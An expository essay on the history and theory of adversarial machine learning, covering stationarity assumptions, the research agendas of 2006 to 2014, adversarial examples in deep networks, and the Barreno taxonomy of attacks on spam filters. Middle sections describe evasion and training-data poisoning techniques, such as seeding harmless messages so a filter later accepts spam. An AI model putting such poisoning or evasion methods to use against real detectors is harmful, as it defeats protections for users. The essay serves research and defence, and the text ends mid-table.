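# Extending pattern classification theory to adversarial settings: the research agenda of the 2010s and what became of it

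## What classical pattern classification assumes about data

Pattern classification is the study of how a machine can assign objects to categories from measurements. A spam filter sorts emails into legitimate and malicious ones, a face recognition system accepts or rejects a person, and an intrusion detection system separates normal network traffic from break-in attempts. Engineers rarely write the rules of such systems by hand. They collect examples whose category they know and run an algorithm that fits a rule to them. The textbook *Pattern Classification* (Duda, Hart and Stork, 2001) sets out the theory and working method, and researchers studying attacks on classifiers later took it as their statement of the classical approach.

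This theory lets a designer work out the best possible rule for a known source of data, the number of examples needed for learning, and the error to expect once the system is running. These results hold only if the data the system classifies in use come from the same source as the examples. Spammers, impostors and intruders have an incentive to violate that condition. A setting is "adversarial" if it contains an attacker, meaning anyone who alters data on purpose to make a classifier fail.

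### A spam filter as a classifier

*Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, opens its account of the subject with a very simple spam filter, which memorises every email the user has marked as spam and blocks any new email that matches one of them. This filter misses a spam message if even one word has been changed. A working filter has to generalise to emails that nobody has labelled yet, so it needs a way of describing emails that places similar ones close together.

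An object is usually described by a feature vector, a list of numbers that each measure one property of the object. Suppose the filter counts only occurrences of "cheap", occurrences of "meeting", and links. An email with two occurrences of "cheap", none of "meeting", and three links becomes the vector x = (2, 0, 3), a point in three-dimensional space. Each email also has a class label y, either L (legitimate) or M (malicious). The algorithm fits its rule to the training data, which are pairs of vectors and labels. The designer keeps back further pairs, the test data, to check the rule. In the literature on attacks, "test data" also covers inputs that arrive after the system goes into service.

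A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. With weights of 1.5 for "cheap", −2 for "meeting" and 0.5 for links, and a threshold of 2, the email above scores 3 + 0 + 1.5 = 4.5 and the filter blocks it. An email with one "cheap", two "meeting"s and one link scores 1.5 − 4 + 0.5 = −2 and is delivered. The points whose score equals the threshold form a flat surface, called the decision boundary, that separates blocked emails from delivered ones.

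The filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate email that it blocks, and a false negative is a malicious email that it delivers. The two are rarely equally harmful. Duda and colleagues use the running example of a fish-packing plant that sorts salmon from sea bass with a camera. Customers will accept some salmon in a can marked "sea bass" but object to the reverse, so the plant should shift its decision boundary to put fewer sea bass in salmon cans, even if more salmon end up in sea bass cans. Likewise, most people would rather delete a few spam messages than have the filter block a job offer.

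### Risk and the Bayes rule

Suppose for a moment that the designer knows the source of the data completely. That means knowing how frequent each class is, P(L) and P(M), and how the features vary within each class, p(x | L) and p(x | M). Bayes' formula then gives the probability that an email with features x is malicious:

P(M | x) = p(x | M) P(M) / p(x)

The risk of a classifier is its expected loss. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct decision, the risk is the probability of error. The Bayes rule chooses, for each x, the class with the higher probability given x. No rule has a lower probability of error. At any given x, the chance of a mistake is the probability of the class that the rule did not choose, so choosing the likelier class minimizes that chance. The overall error is the average of these chances over all x, so minimizing each of them minimizes the average. The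 error that remains is the Bayes risk, and it comes from the overlap between the classes.

A small example will be useful later. Let the filter compress each email into one number x. Legitimate emails follow the normal distribution N(−2, 1), the bell curve with mean −2 and variance 1, malicious ones follow N(+2, 1), and the two classes are equally frequent. The logarithm of the ratio p(x | M) / p(x | L) is

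((x + 2)² − (x − 2)²) / 2 = 4x

which is positive exactly when x is positive. So the Bayes rule is to block everything above 0, the point halfway between the means. A malicious email gets through if it lies more than two standard deviations below its own mean, which happens with probability 0.023. By symmetry, legitimate emails end up on the wrong side just as often. The error is therefore 2.3%, and no other rule based on x can beat it. For any two normal distributions with equal variance σ² and equal frequency, the textbook's chapter on *Bayesian decision theory* gives the error as the area of the standard bell curve beyond a = |μ₂ − μ₁| / (2σ), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means. Here a = 2.

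The threshold moves when one kind of error is worse than the other. If blocking a legitimate email is ten times as bad as delivering a spam message, the filter should block only where the ratio exceeds 10, which means above x = ln(10)/4 ≈ 0.58. False positives then fall to 0.5% of legitimate mail, while false negatives rise to 7.7% of spam.

For cases where the class frequencies may change unpredictably, the same chapter recommends the minimax criterion, which chooses the boundary with the smallest worst-case risk over all frequencies. The threshold 0 already meets this criterion in the example because both classes have the same error rate. If spam grew from half of all mail to nine-tenths, the error would stay at 2.3%. According to the chapter, the criterion is used more in game theory, where "you have a hostile opponent", than in traditional pattern recognition. The chapter's analysis also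 keeps the curves p(x | L) and p(x | M) fixed, whereas a spammer who rewrites messages changes one of them.

### Learning when nobody knows the distribution

In practice the designer has a sample but no formula for the distribution. The standard substitute for the Bayes rule is empirical risk minimisation, in which the designer fixes a class of candidate classifiers, such as all linear ones, and chooses the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) calls the premise behind this method the stationarity assumption, meaning that future data follow the same distribution as the training data. This assumption lets the designer replace the problem of predicting well with that of fitting the training data well.

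For a fixed classifier, each training email is like a coin toss that comes up "mistake" with a probability equal to the classifier's true risk. Over many tosses, the share of mistakes settles near that probability, provided the emails meet the usual condition of being independent and identically distributed. If a thousand training emails are copies of a single message, they provide only about as much information about the risk as one email. If next month's mail comes from a different distribution, the share of mistakes on the training emails may not be close to the classifier's risk on the new mail.

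A good fit to the sample is still not enough, since the memorising filter fits its sample perfectly. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced the framework for working out how large the sample must be before low training error implies low true error for whichever candidate the algorithm picks. The framework is now called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". In the paper's example, an urn holds a very large number of marbles of S different types. Whatever the proportions of the types, 200 × (S + ln 100) draws are enough to have a more than 99% chance of seeing types that together make up at least 99% of the urn. For ten types, that is about 2,900 draws.

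The argument for classifiers is similar. Suppose the class contains a finite number |H| of candidates, at least one of which never errs. Call a candidate bad if its true error exceeds ε.

1. A bad candidate labels a single random example correctly with probability at most 1 − ε.
2. It labels m independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm).
3. The chance that any bad candidate survives all m examples is therefore at most |H| e^(−εm).
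4. This chance falls to δ or below once m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε.

With a thousand candidates, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the formula gives 231 examples. With a million candidates it gives 369, only 138 more. The number of examples needed for a given guarantee is called the sample complexity. If no candidate is perfect, the guarantee is only that the learned classifier's error will be within ε of the best candidate's.

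Step 2 relies on the examples being independent and coming from one distribution. Multiplying the probabilities requires independence, and using the same 1 − ε in every factor requires a single distribution. The conclusion also depends on that distribution, because the error that stays below ε is measured under it. Valiant allows the distribution to be "determined arbitrarily by nature", but it must be fixed before the examples are drawn, so the result doesn't protect against an attacker who changes it afterwards.

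There are infinitely many linear classifiers, so their sample complexity cannot be bounded by counting candidates. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, replaces the count. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "block everything above t" on a line have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but can never block the lower of two points and deliver the higher one. Straight lines in a plane can label some sets of three points in every possible way, but no set of four, and linear classifiers with d features have VC dimension d + 1. Sample complexity grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, and a class with infinite VC dimension has no PAC guarantee. The proofs still assume independent draws from the same fixed distribution.

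PAC bounds hold for every distribution but are often too loose to predict how well a particular filter will do, so designers estimate its error directly. In k-fold cross-validation, they split the collected data into k parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, repeat this for each part, and average the results. In the bootstrap, they draw new samples from the collected data with replacement. The review *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) covers both methods, including how to choose k and how to use the bootstrap to gauge the uncertainty of an estimate. Because both methods test only on data the designer collected, they can only estimate error on more data of the same kind, whatever the choice of k.

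### The design cycle

Duda and colleagues arrange the practical work into a design cycle:

- collect data, for training as well as for testing
- choose features
- choose a model, meaning a type of classifier
- train the classifier
- evaluate it, and go back to an earlier step if the result is not good enough

Designers choose features and a model using prior knowledge about the problem and the characteristics of the collected data, so unrepresentative data affect every later step. The design cycle ends when the evaluation is satisfactory and does not cover what happens once the system is in service. Under stationarity it does not need to, because the evaluation data come from the same distribution as the data the system will later classify.

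### What an attacker changes

Two further assumptions lie behind the single fixed distribution, and the formulas do not show them.

Classical pattern classification assumes that the source of the data does not react to the classifier. This holds for a packing plant that sorts fish by lightness, because salmon don't change colour in response to its threshold. Spammers, however, routinely change their messages to evade filters. Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013), in *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, give the example of a spammer who finds out that a filter penalises "cheap" and writes "che4p" instead. When the designer retrains the filter to penalise "che4p" too, the spammer switches to another spelling. They also describe the wave of image spam in 2006 and 2007, when spammers put their text into attached pictures to avoid filters that analysed words. Designers responded with signatures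 of known spam images and software that reads text in pictures, but spammers defeated both by adding visual noise. Designers then trained filters on visual features. Image spam later declined, though Roli and colleagues leave open whether the filters deterred it or it had become too expensive to send.

Classical pattern classification assumes that the noise in the data is random. The chapter on *Bayesian decision theory* justifies its heavy use of the normal distribution this way, because many patterns look like an ideal prototype corrupted by a large number of small random processes, and the sum of many small independent disturbances is approximately normal. Random disturbances also tend to cancel. In a linear classifier with 10,000 features, each with weight +1 or −1, shifting every feature by 0.1 in a random direction typically moves the score by about 10. If someone who knows the weights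 picks the directions, shifts of the same size all push the score the same way and move it by 1,000. Real attackers have less freedom, since a spam message must still advertise a product, but a model of random noise doesn't show what they can do within such limits.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, put the stationarity assumption into a form that shows where it breaks. Write p_D for the distribution of the data collected during design, p_tr for that of the training data and p_ts for that of the data the classifier has to label. Stationarity means that

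p_tr(Y) = p_ts(Y) = p_D(Y) and p_tr(X | Y) = p_ts(X | Y) = p_D(X | Y)

where Y is the class and X the features. Someone who disguises spam after training (evasion) changes p_ts(X | M). Someone who plants misleading examples in the training data (poisoning) changes p_tr. The other terms can stay as they were, so an attack need not disturb everything at once.

Data sources also change when nobody is attacking. People write about new subjects, companies redesign their newsletters, and an email filter trained two years ago slowly gets worse. Researchers call this concept drift, and it also violates stationarity. But drift does not depend on where the decision boundary lies. It moves emails across the boundary in both directions, and a filter retrained on recent mail usually recovers. Attackers adapt their inputs to the classifier, so replacing it changes which inputs work best for them. There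 is therefore no single future distribution to estimate without specifying the attacker's goals and capabilities.

Continual retraining, the standard remedy for drift, can help an attacker. It relaxes the stationarity assumption enough to follow slow changes, as Barreno and colleagues point out, but it also lets an attacker steer those changes, and a gradual attempt may be hard to detect. Evaluation under drift, according to Biggio and colleagues, is meant to show whether a classifier recovers quickly after a change, whereas evaluation under attack is meant to find the most relevant threats before the system goes into service.

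Cross-validation does not reveal any of this in advance. On a few thousand draws from the two bell curves above, it would return an error close to 2.3%, even if it were run the day before a spammer began to rewrite messages.

### The claim of 2014

This was the background when Biggio and colleagues wrote, in April 2014, that the extension of pattern classification theory and design methods to adversarial settings had "not yet been pursued in a systematic way". They knew of many earlier studies, but considered them sparse and mostly tied to single applications. They named three open issues:

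1. analysing the vulnerabilities of classification algorithms, and the attacks that exploit them
2. developing methods to assess a classifier's security against those attacks, which classical performance evaluation cannot do
3. developing design methods that guarantee security in adversarial environments

Their own paper addresses the first two with a procedure for simulating attacks during design, and leaves the third as a separate open problem. A year earlier, Roli and colleagues had similarly written that simulated attacks might suggest specific countermeasures, but that nobody yet knew how to design a general-purpose secure classifier.

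## What researchers asked for between 2006 and 2014, and why the work was scattered

Researchers had been publishing lists of open issues since 2006. Biggio and colleagues named three in 2014, and some issues had stayed on the lists throughout.

### Four agendas

Barreno and colleagues closed their 2006 paper with five research directions. They first asked whether evasion becomes trivial if an attacker knows everything about a classifier, and which attacks remain possible for someone who knows nothing. They next asked whether game theory could suggest a way of retraining a filter that avoids an arms race. They wanted to measure the effects of attacks, so that designers could compare algorithms and calculate risks. They also wanted proven limits on how much information a classifier gives away, since these would limit how well an attacker can reconstruct it. Finally, they asked when the side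 effects of an attack, such as drift or unusual patterns in the data, reveal the attacker. The paper also proposed some defences, among them penalising complicated classifiers during training and adding randomness to the decision boundary, but it described this work as speculative and left the question of whether the defences help to later research.

Two years later, *Open problems in the security of learning* (Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues, 2008) set out three broader directions: finding bounds on the attacker's influence, working out what different kinds of information and influence are worth to an attacker, and developing techniques for secure learning. The emphasis had shifted a little since 2006, from proving limits on what leaks out of a classifier to bounding what an attacker can do to it.

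In September 2012, 29 researchers from computer security and machine learning met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. According to Dagstuhl's workshop summary, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*, they discussed how to build an attacker into a learning framework and how to get security guarantees from game theory. They also saw a need for benchmarks and a proper definition of the security objective. In the manifesto that followed under the same title, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013) wrote that research on learning techniques with provable robustness guarantees had been limited, and stressed the need for new formal approaches that provide such guarantees.

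The fourth agenda came from signal processing. Mauro Barni of the University of Siena works on problems such as digital watermarking, which hides a mark in an image or recording, and multimedia forensics, which examines where a picture came from and whether someone altered it. In his December 2012 keynote, *Adversary-aware signal processing*, Barni listed yes-or-no questions from several areas, such as whether a particular camera took an image, whether an email is spam, and whether a fingerprint belongs to a particular person. Somebody may want to corrupt the answer to each of these questions, and Barni proposed a general theory of "adversarial hypothesis testing" to cover them all.

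| | Attacker's knowledge and power | Proofs | Measurement | Other aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | How much secrecy matters | Limits on what a classifier leaks | Effects of attacks, for comparing algorithms | Retraining without an arms race; detecting attackers |
| Barreno and colleagues, 2008 | What each capability is worth | Limits on the attacker's influence | – | Secure learning techniques |
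| Dagstuhl, 2012, and Joseph and colleagues, 2013 | How to include an attacker in learning | Formal methods with provable guarantees | A defined security objective; benchmarks | Transparency; human operators; new applications |
| Barni, 2012 | What the attacker knows of the defender's move | Best strategies for both sides | Practical methods compared with the theoretical optimum | Links between fields; attackers with limited computing power |

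Everyone on this list wanted guarantees, and three of the four agendas proposed using game theory. This agreement is a little less significant than it looks, because many of the same people were involved. Anthony Joseph, Doug Tygar and Blaine Nelson signed the 2006 and 2008 papers and helped to run the 2012 workshop. Fabio Roli, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, also helped to organise the workshop, and Battista Biggio and Giorgio Fumera attended it. Barni is the closest to an independent source. He did not take part in the workshop, and he told his audience that he had been surprised to learn that a field called adversarial machine learning existed.

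The agendas differ most in scope. Barni wanted one theory for watermarks, fingerprints, spam and network traffic. He started with data sources whose statistics both sides know, and treated learning from examples as an extension. Barreno and colleagues started from learning algorithms. Participants at Dagstuhl also worried that security practitioners were uneasy about machine learning and reluctant to use it, a problem no theorem would settle. They were therefore interested in methods that people can inspect and in keeping a human operator involved.

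Researchers also disagreed about method. Barreno and colleagues wanted measurements in 2006, but they warned against simply testing an algorithm against a particular type of attack, because attackers would then devise types that the evaluation had not covered. In 2014 Biggio and colleagues still simulated attacks. They accepted that their results depended on the data used, but argued that the mathematical alternative needs a full model of the problem and of the attacker's behaviour, which may be very difficult to build for a real application. Both points seem right, though a proof is also limited to the attacks its model allows.

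### Why the results did not add up

Biggio and colleagues gave the most specific explanation of why the work was scattered. Most earlier authors had studied one application, one classifier and one attack, either to expose an unknown weakness or to test a system against a known attack. They built their tests from rules of thumb suited to the problem at hand, so designers working on other problems could not use those procedures directly.

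Testing only one attack can even lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about a system. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tried to evade their own detector of malicious PDF files. Against a nonlinear classifier, one whose decision boundary can curve, their most aggressive strategy worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files. They had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the nonlinear transformation inside the classifier was too hard to invert. According to *Wild Patterns* (2018), a history of the field by two of its participants, Biggio and Roli, the strategy was good enough only for linear classifiers, and a team that included Šrndić and Laskov then wrote an attack for nonlinear ones. The new attack follows the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest. In 2014 Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after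 all.

Biggio and colleagues found that the few available theoretical models did not yet give designers practical guidelines or tools. A 2004 model by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues shows why. As Barreno and colleagues summarize it, the classifier incurs a cost for measuring each feature and the attacker incurs a cost for changing it. The model yields an optimal strategy for the classifier if the two sides have complete information about each other, but the designer of a real spam filter doesn't know the spammer's costs. Biggio and Roli later raised a similar doubt about game-theoretic defences in general, because real attackers may not pursue the objectives that these models assume.

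Another explanation is that the people who knew about attacks and the people who knew about learning rarely worked together. The organisers of a 2007 NeurIPS workshop, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, said they wanted to start a dialogue between the two groups and find out whether different security applications shared problems, solutions or theoretical results. Four years later, in *Computer Security and Machine Learning*, Rieck complained that many researchers had used security "solely as a playground for benchmarking learning methods". They measured accuracy and speed, and a substantial body of work ignored whether a method could withstand an attack. Security specialists were sceptical of learning altogether. Rieck's talk slides, published by the European project SysSec (2011), showed the two communities separately under the heading "What's wrong?".

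Barni saw the same thing across a wider range of fields, where researchers kept reinventing the same solutions. In his own case the ignorance was one-sided, because at least some machine learning researchers were reading the watermarking literature six years before his talk. Barreno and colleagues cited work on probing attacks against watermark detectors in 2006.

The last explanation is that researchers had no shared model of the attacker. Barreno and colleagues had published a classification of attacks in 2006, and others adopted its terms, but there was no agreed way to state how much an attacker knows and how much the attacker can change. Biggio and colleagues observed that earlier papers had discussed the attacker's knowledge only qualitatively, and mostly with one application in mind. One team might report that its filter resists an attacker who knows nothing about the filter and can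 change five words, while another might report the same for an attacker who has full knowledge and can change fifty. Both could call their filters "robust", and a reader could not tell from that word how different the results were.

Signal processing had the same trouble with definitions. The abstract of Barni's talk, published by the Signal Processing Society, gives the example of watermarking, where researchers took several years to recognise that robustness and security are conflicting requirements that call for different countermeasures. Barni calls a method robust if it copes with unplanned disturbances, such as noise, and secure if it copes with disturbances chosen by an opponent.

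All of these explanations come from people who were proposing a remedy, and none rests on a systematic count of papers. The results did not fit together even though researchers had plenty of places to meet and publish. Biggio and Roli list the 2007 workshop, a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, the Dagstuhl workshop, and an annual workshop on AI and security that reached its tenth edition in 2017.

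Another cause, inferred here, is that a theory with an attacker in it depends more on the application than classical theory does. Classical theory needs only a source of data, and its theorems hold whatever that source is. A theory with an attacker must also specify which changes the attacker can make, and these differ from one application to the next. Spammers can misspell words as long as people can still read the advertisement. Malware writers can add code that never runs, but must not break the code that does the damage. Barni noted that distortion is "not an issue" for someone trying to pass as another person in a biometric system. So even researchers who read everything would have had trouble combining a result about spam with one about fingerprints. Biggio and colleagues come close to saying this when they admit that their general method offers only high-level guidelines, because detailed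 ones depend on the constraints of each application.

### A second literature on the same problem

In December 2013, before the paper by Biggio and colleagues had appeared in its journal, another group came upon evasion while studying deep neural networks, classifiers that pass an image through many layers of simple computations. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wrote that they had expected these networks to tolerate small changes to an image, since a small change does not turn one object into another. They found that they could change a network's answer with a perturbation too small for people to see, as long as they chose it deliberately and not at random. The altered images often fooled other networks too, including some trained on different data. They called these images "adversarial examples", a term still used today.

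Biggio and Roli argue that much of the later work developed separately from the earlier research. They trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied how spammers could trick linear filters, and call it a misconception that it began in 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented their paper at a conference. The gradient attack on nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, came out in September 2013, three months before the paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Biggio and Roli call the two discoveries parallel and say they started from different premises, since one group wanted to know how to evade security systems and the other wanted to interpret what networks had learned. They say later researchers then rediscovered several things already in the older literature.

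Biggio and Roli have an interest in this story, because they co-wrote much of the neglected work. Several things support them all the same.

Szegedy and colleagues presented their finding as a question about the stability of networks and did not mention spammers or intruders. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began their review of related work with that paper and remarked that people often took adversarial examples for a flaw of deep networks "even though linear classifiers have the same problem". Anyone who had followed the research on spam would have known this about linear classifiers for a decade. The Dagstuhl participants, meanwhile, did not expect the next big development to come from image recognition. Joseph and colleagues mentioned computer vision in 2013 only as one of several possible future applications, mainly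 because of biometrics.

*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey by other researchers, agrees that recent papers on deep networks "seem unaware of the earlier research". It adds that work before Szegedy and colleagues generally concerned attacks on systems with a security function. The survey provides some corroboration, although it also notes that others had made the same observation earlier.

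The separation also caused practical problems. In 2016 researchers proposed a defence called distillation, which in effect hides the gradient from an attacker. In 2017 four of them and two others defeated it by training a substitute classifier, finding inputs that fooled it, and using those inputs against the original. Biggio and Roli point out that the 2013 gradient paper had already described attacks through a substitute.

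Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues almost certainly knew the earlier research. Their 2015 paper, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, cites the 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues and its 2010 successor, as well as the 2013 gradient attack and the 2014 paper on security evaluation. Biggio and Roli's account needs correcting here, because it lists the 2015 paper among those that implicitly accept the wrong start date. Papernot and colleagues did not adopt the earlier framework, however, and they gave old terms new meanings. In the older classification, a "targeted" attack is one aimed at particular inputs, but they used the word for attacks meant to produce a particular wrong answer. Biggio and Roli added a footnote to prevent confusion between the two meanings.

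The date of 2004 is also only one community's starting point. Barreno and colleagues named a 1993 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, on learning from maliciously corrupted examples, as the earliest theoretical work they knew of. The survey *Security Matters* (2018) goes back further and describes two origins. One is Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory, which led to methods that minimise the worst-case loss, and the other is information security. By that account, separate literatures existed well before deep learning added another.

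*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper on a common type of image classifier, continues this habit by crediting Szegedy and colleagues with the first empirical observation of the phenomenon. The credit is defensible if the phenomenon is a change that people cannot see, because Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that causes a mistake, whereas the 2013 gradient attack looked for the most confident mistake within a limit on the size of the change. But a reader who starts there would not learn that the subject has a longer history.

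### The verdict of 2022 and after

The large amount of work on deep networks did not quickly produce the missing theory. In their 2018 history, Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on adversarial examples from the previous two years. That same year, the organisers of a NeurIPS workshop on security in machine learning still complained of a lack of theoretical tools, and observed that most work covered a small set of applications and threat models. The *Call for Papers* for another workshop said that there were no clear formal definitions of security suited to machine learning systems. Barni had made much the same complaint in 2012.

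Researchers met at Dagstuhl again in July 2022. The seminar report, *Security of Machine Learning* (Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), states that despite a substantial body of research "no comprehensive theory and design methodology is currently known". The wording is close to that of 2014, and Biggio contributed to both statements. The 2022 statement was more the premise of the meeting than its result, since the same abstract goes on to describe what "the proposed seminar" will do. Still, it had broader backing than the 2014 statement. Nicholas Carlini, one of the four organisers, was known for breaking defences for deep networks, so people from both literatures now agreed that no such theory or methodology was known.

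The organisers granted that defences existed against both evasion and poisoning, but wrote that most were heuristic and had no formal guarantees for real-world use. The very basic questions they set for the week were whether anyone could formalise "adversarial robustness", what guarantees to expect, and how these would differ from those of ordinary learning theory. The report suggests theoretical foundations as a possible topic for a working group, but none of the four groups in its table of contents has that title.

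One group discussed how to keep a malware detector up to date without making it forget older malware. The group found that existing methods were heuristics evaluated only by experiment, and that they dealt mainly with new categories of data and hardly with attackers. Sixteen years earlier, Barreno and colleagues had asked for a secure way of retraining.

In 2014, Biggio, Fumera and Roli complained of many separate studies, each with its own application. Another group, which looked at the practical value of the research, found that by 2022 a few applications attracted most of the attention. The group thought computer vision had more than enough papers on effective attacks, while areas that might appeal more to real attackers, such as finance, had too few. Most tests used standard image collections and bore little resemblance to systems in use.

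The group blamed this partly on incentives. Companies rarely open their systems to researchers. Getting permission to test one can take months, and testing without it can lead to legal trouble. Once a company fixes the weakness, nobody else can repeat the experiment or try to improve on it, so the paper gets few citations. These are four researchers' conjectures, but they would also help explain why a common benchmark won out over realistic applications. Researchers could finally compare results once they shared a collection of images and a fixed limit on how far each pixel may change, but few spammers or malware writers work under that limit.

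The most comparable recent assessment, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, is gloomier. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the move to large language models has made the problems harder even to define. Researchers can count an image classifier's wrong labels, but someone has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. It is also harder to check that a defence has not damaged the system, because researchers have to test whether the model has kept its general abilities, not just its accuracy on one task. Many leading models are also available only through a company's online interface. The company may change the model at any time, often without announcing it, so a team repeating an experiment may be testing a different system.

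## Describing the attacker

The one-dimensional spam filter from the earlier example blocks every email that scores above 0. It misses 2.3% of spam when nobody disguises any. It misses 16% if spammers can lower the score of each message by 1, 50% if they can lower it by 2, and 84% if they can lower it by 3. The filter is the same in every case, so nobody can check the claim "this filter is secure" until someone specifies what the spammers can do.

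The same holds for training data. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) remark that if an attacker has arbitrary control over all of it, it is hard to see how a classifier could learn anything useful. Every classifier fails against an attacker without limits and withstands one who can do nothing, so a useful security claim has to specify limits between these extremes.

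In computer security these limits belong to the threat model, which describes what attackers want and what they can do. It accompanies a security goal, a requirement whose violation compromises something worth protecting. Barreno and colleagues give classifiers two such goals. The integrity goal is to keep attackers from reaching what the system protects, and false negatives violate it. The availability goal is to keep attackers from disrupting normal operation. False positives tend to violate it because the classifier then turns legitimate users away.

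### Three axes and eight kinds of attack

The 2010 paper sorts attacks along three axes, extending the classification that its authors had published in 2006.

Influence separates causative attacks, which poison the training data, from exploratory attacks, which target the finished classifier without affecting its training. Exploratory attackers usually try to evade the classifier, and sometimes send test messages to find out how it responds. Security violation describes whether an attack damages integrity or availability. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, which concern one particular input, to indiscriminate attacks, which succeed if the classifier fails on any input in a broad class.

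The axes are independent, so there are at least eight kinds of attack. For a spam filter they look like this:

| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Train the filter to accept one planned spam message | Train it to accept any one of many variants |
| Causative, availability | Train the filter to block one legitimate message, such as an order to a competitor | Train it to block legitimate mail in general |
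| Exploratory, integrity | Disguise one chosen spam message | Disguise several campaigns and use whichever gets through |
| Exploratory, availability | Flood one person's inbox with unwanted replies | Flood any inbox in an organisation |

The causative attack on integrity takes preparation. Suppose a spammer wants to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before the campaign, the spammer sends harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur cannot distinguish the two, so if it learns to accept the harmless one, it will accept the advertisement too. The attack fails if the filter does not retrain before the campaign starts, and it works less well for words such as "Viagra" that the filter already treats as strong signs of spam.

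In the causative attack on availability, the spammer mixes ordinary words into obvious spam. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and begins to block normal mail. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the spammer benefits because users who lose too many legitimate messages are likely to switch the filter off, and then they see the advertisements.

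Exploratory attacks on integrity include disguising words and altering headers. According to Huang and colleagues, most known attacks by real spammers are of this kind.

The last row of the table is the weakest part of the scheme. In the paper's example, a spammer puts the victim's address in the "From" field of a huge campaign, and the victim receives so many error messages, holiday replies and angry complaints that they can't find their legitimate mail. This attack hardly involves the classifier. Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks on learning components, and suspected that an attacker who cannot influence training has easier ways to cause disruption. One of their hypothetical cases does involve the filter. Some filters use slow image processing to find advertisements in pictures, so a flood of emails with pictures could delay everybody's mail.

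Huang and colleagues added a third violation, privacy, in which the attacker uses a classifier's answers to extract confidential information about its training data or its users. They also widened the definition of an availability attack to cover any attack that causes so many errors, of both types, that the system becomes effectively unusable.

### The two games

A label such as "targeted causative integrity attack" tells a designer what to worry about but not how much damage to expect. For that, the 2010 paper describes attack and defence as a game, in which the influence axis fixes the moves and the other two axes shape the costs. The exploratory game goes as follows:

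1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A_E for producing the data on which the classifier will have to work.
3. Chance supplies a training set D from a distribution P_T that neither side chose.
4. The algorithm turns it into a classifier, f = H(D).
5. The attacker's procedure turns D and f into an evaluation distribution, P_E = A_E(D, f).
6. Chance supplies an evaluation set E from P_E, and the total cost is the sum of C(x, f(x), y) over all examples (x, y) in E.

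Both sides have made all their choices by the end of step 2, and the later steps only carry them out. In the causative game, the attacker also chooses a second procedure, A_T, at step 2. This procedure determines the training distribution at step 3, so P_T = A_T, and the rest of the game is unchanged. The attacker can therefore influence the classifier f itself as well as the data it classifies.

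The defender commits to an algorithm before seeing any manipulated data. The attacker knows that algorithm and often something about the training data. The setting determines how much of the training data D and the classifier f the procedure A_E can use. In the least restrictive case, it has both in full. In others, it has part of the training data, knows only what type of classifier f is, or has to learn about f by sending it queries.

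The function C assigns a cost to every combination of an input, its true class and its predicted class. The costs are high for false negatives in an integrity attack and for false positives in an availability attack. They are concentrated on a few inputs in a targeted attack and spread across many in an indiscriminate one.

In the one-dimensional filter example, blocking a legitimate email again costs ten times as much as delivering a spam message, here 10 against 1. Let E contain 1,000 emails, half of them spam. If A_E leaves the spam unchanged, the expected cost is 64 at threshold 0.58 and 125 at threshold 0, so a designer who ignores attackers picks 0.58. If A_E instead lowers the score of every spam message by 2, the expected costs are 384 and 364, and the designer has picked the worse threshold. Each side's best choice depends on the other's, so this is a game rather than a single optimisation.

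Barreno and colleagues mostly assume, for simplicity, that whatever harms the defender benefits the attacker to a similar degree, though they say their arguments do not depend on this. The assumption is doubtful for spam, because an advertiser gains nothing when a filter blocks somebody's job offer. They also describe a repeated game, in which both sides remember earlier rounds and try to keep their accumulated losses low. Huang and colleagues later merged the two games into one, treating the exploratory game as the special case in which the attacker does not use the training procedure.

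The games fix the order of moves but only loosely define the moves themselves. The six steps don't limit the distributions that A_E can produce, so against the one-dimensional filter, the attacker could win by choosing a P_E in which every spam message scores −5. Barreno and colleagues generally assume that the attacker can generate arbitrary inputs, but they add that many settings impose significant restrictions. For example, when staff carefully label the training data by hand, the attacker cannot choose the labels. The games don't include such restrictions, so they have to be specified separately.

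### Goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

In their 2014 paper, Biggio and colleagues gave designers a form for writing down the restrictions. The designer assumes a rational attacker and states the attacker's goal, knowledge of the classifier, and capability to manipulate data. The attacker's best strategy follows from these three. The table shows the form filled in for their example of a spammer who changes words to get past a linear filter.

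| Component | What the designer states | The spammer who changes words |
|---|---|---|
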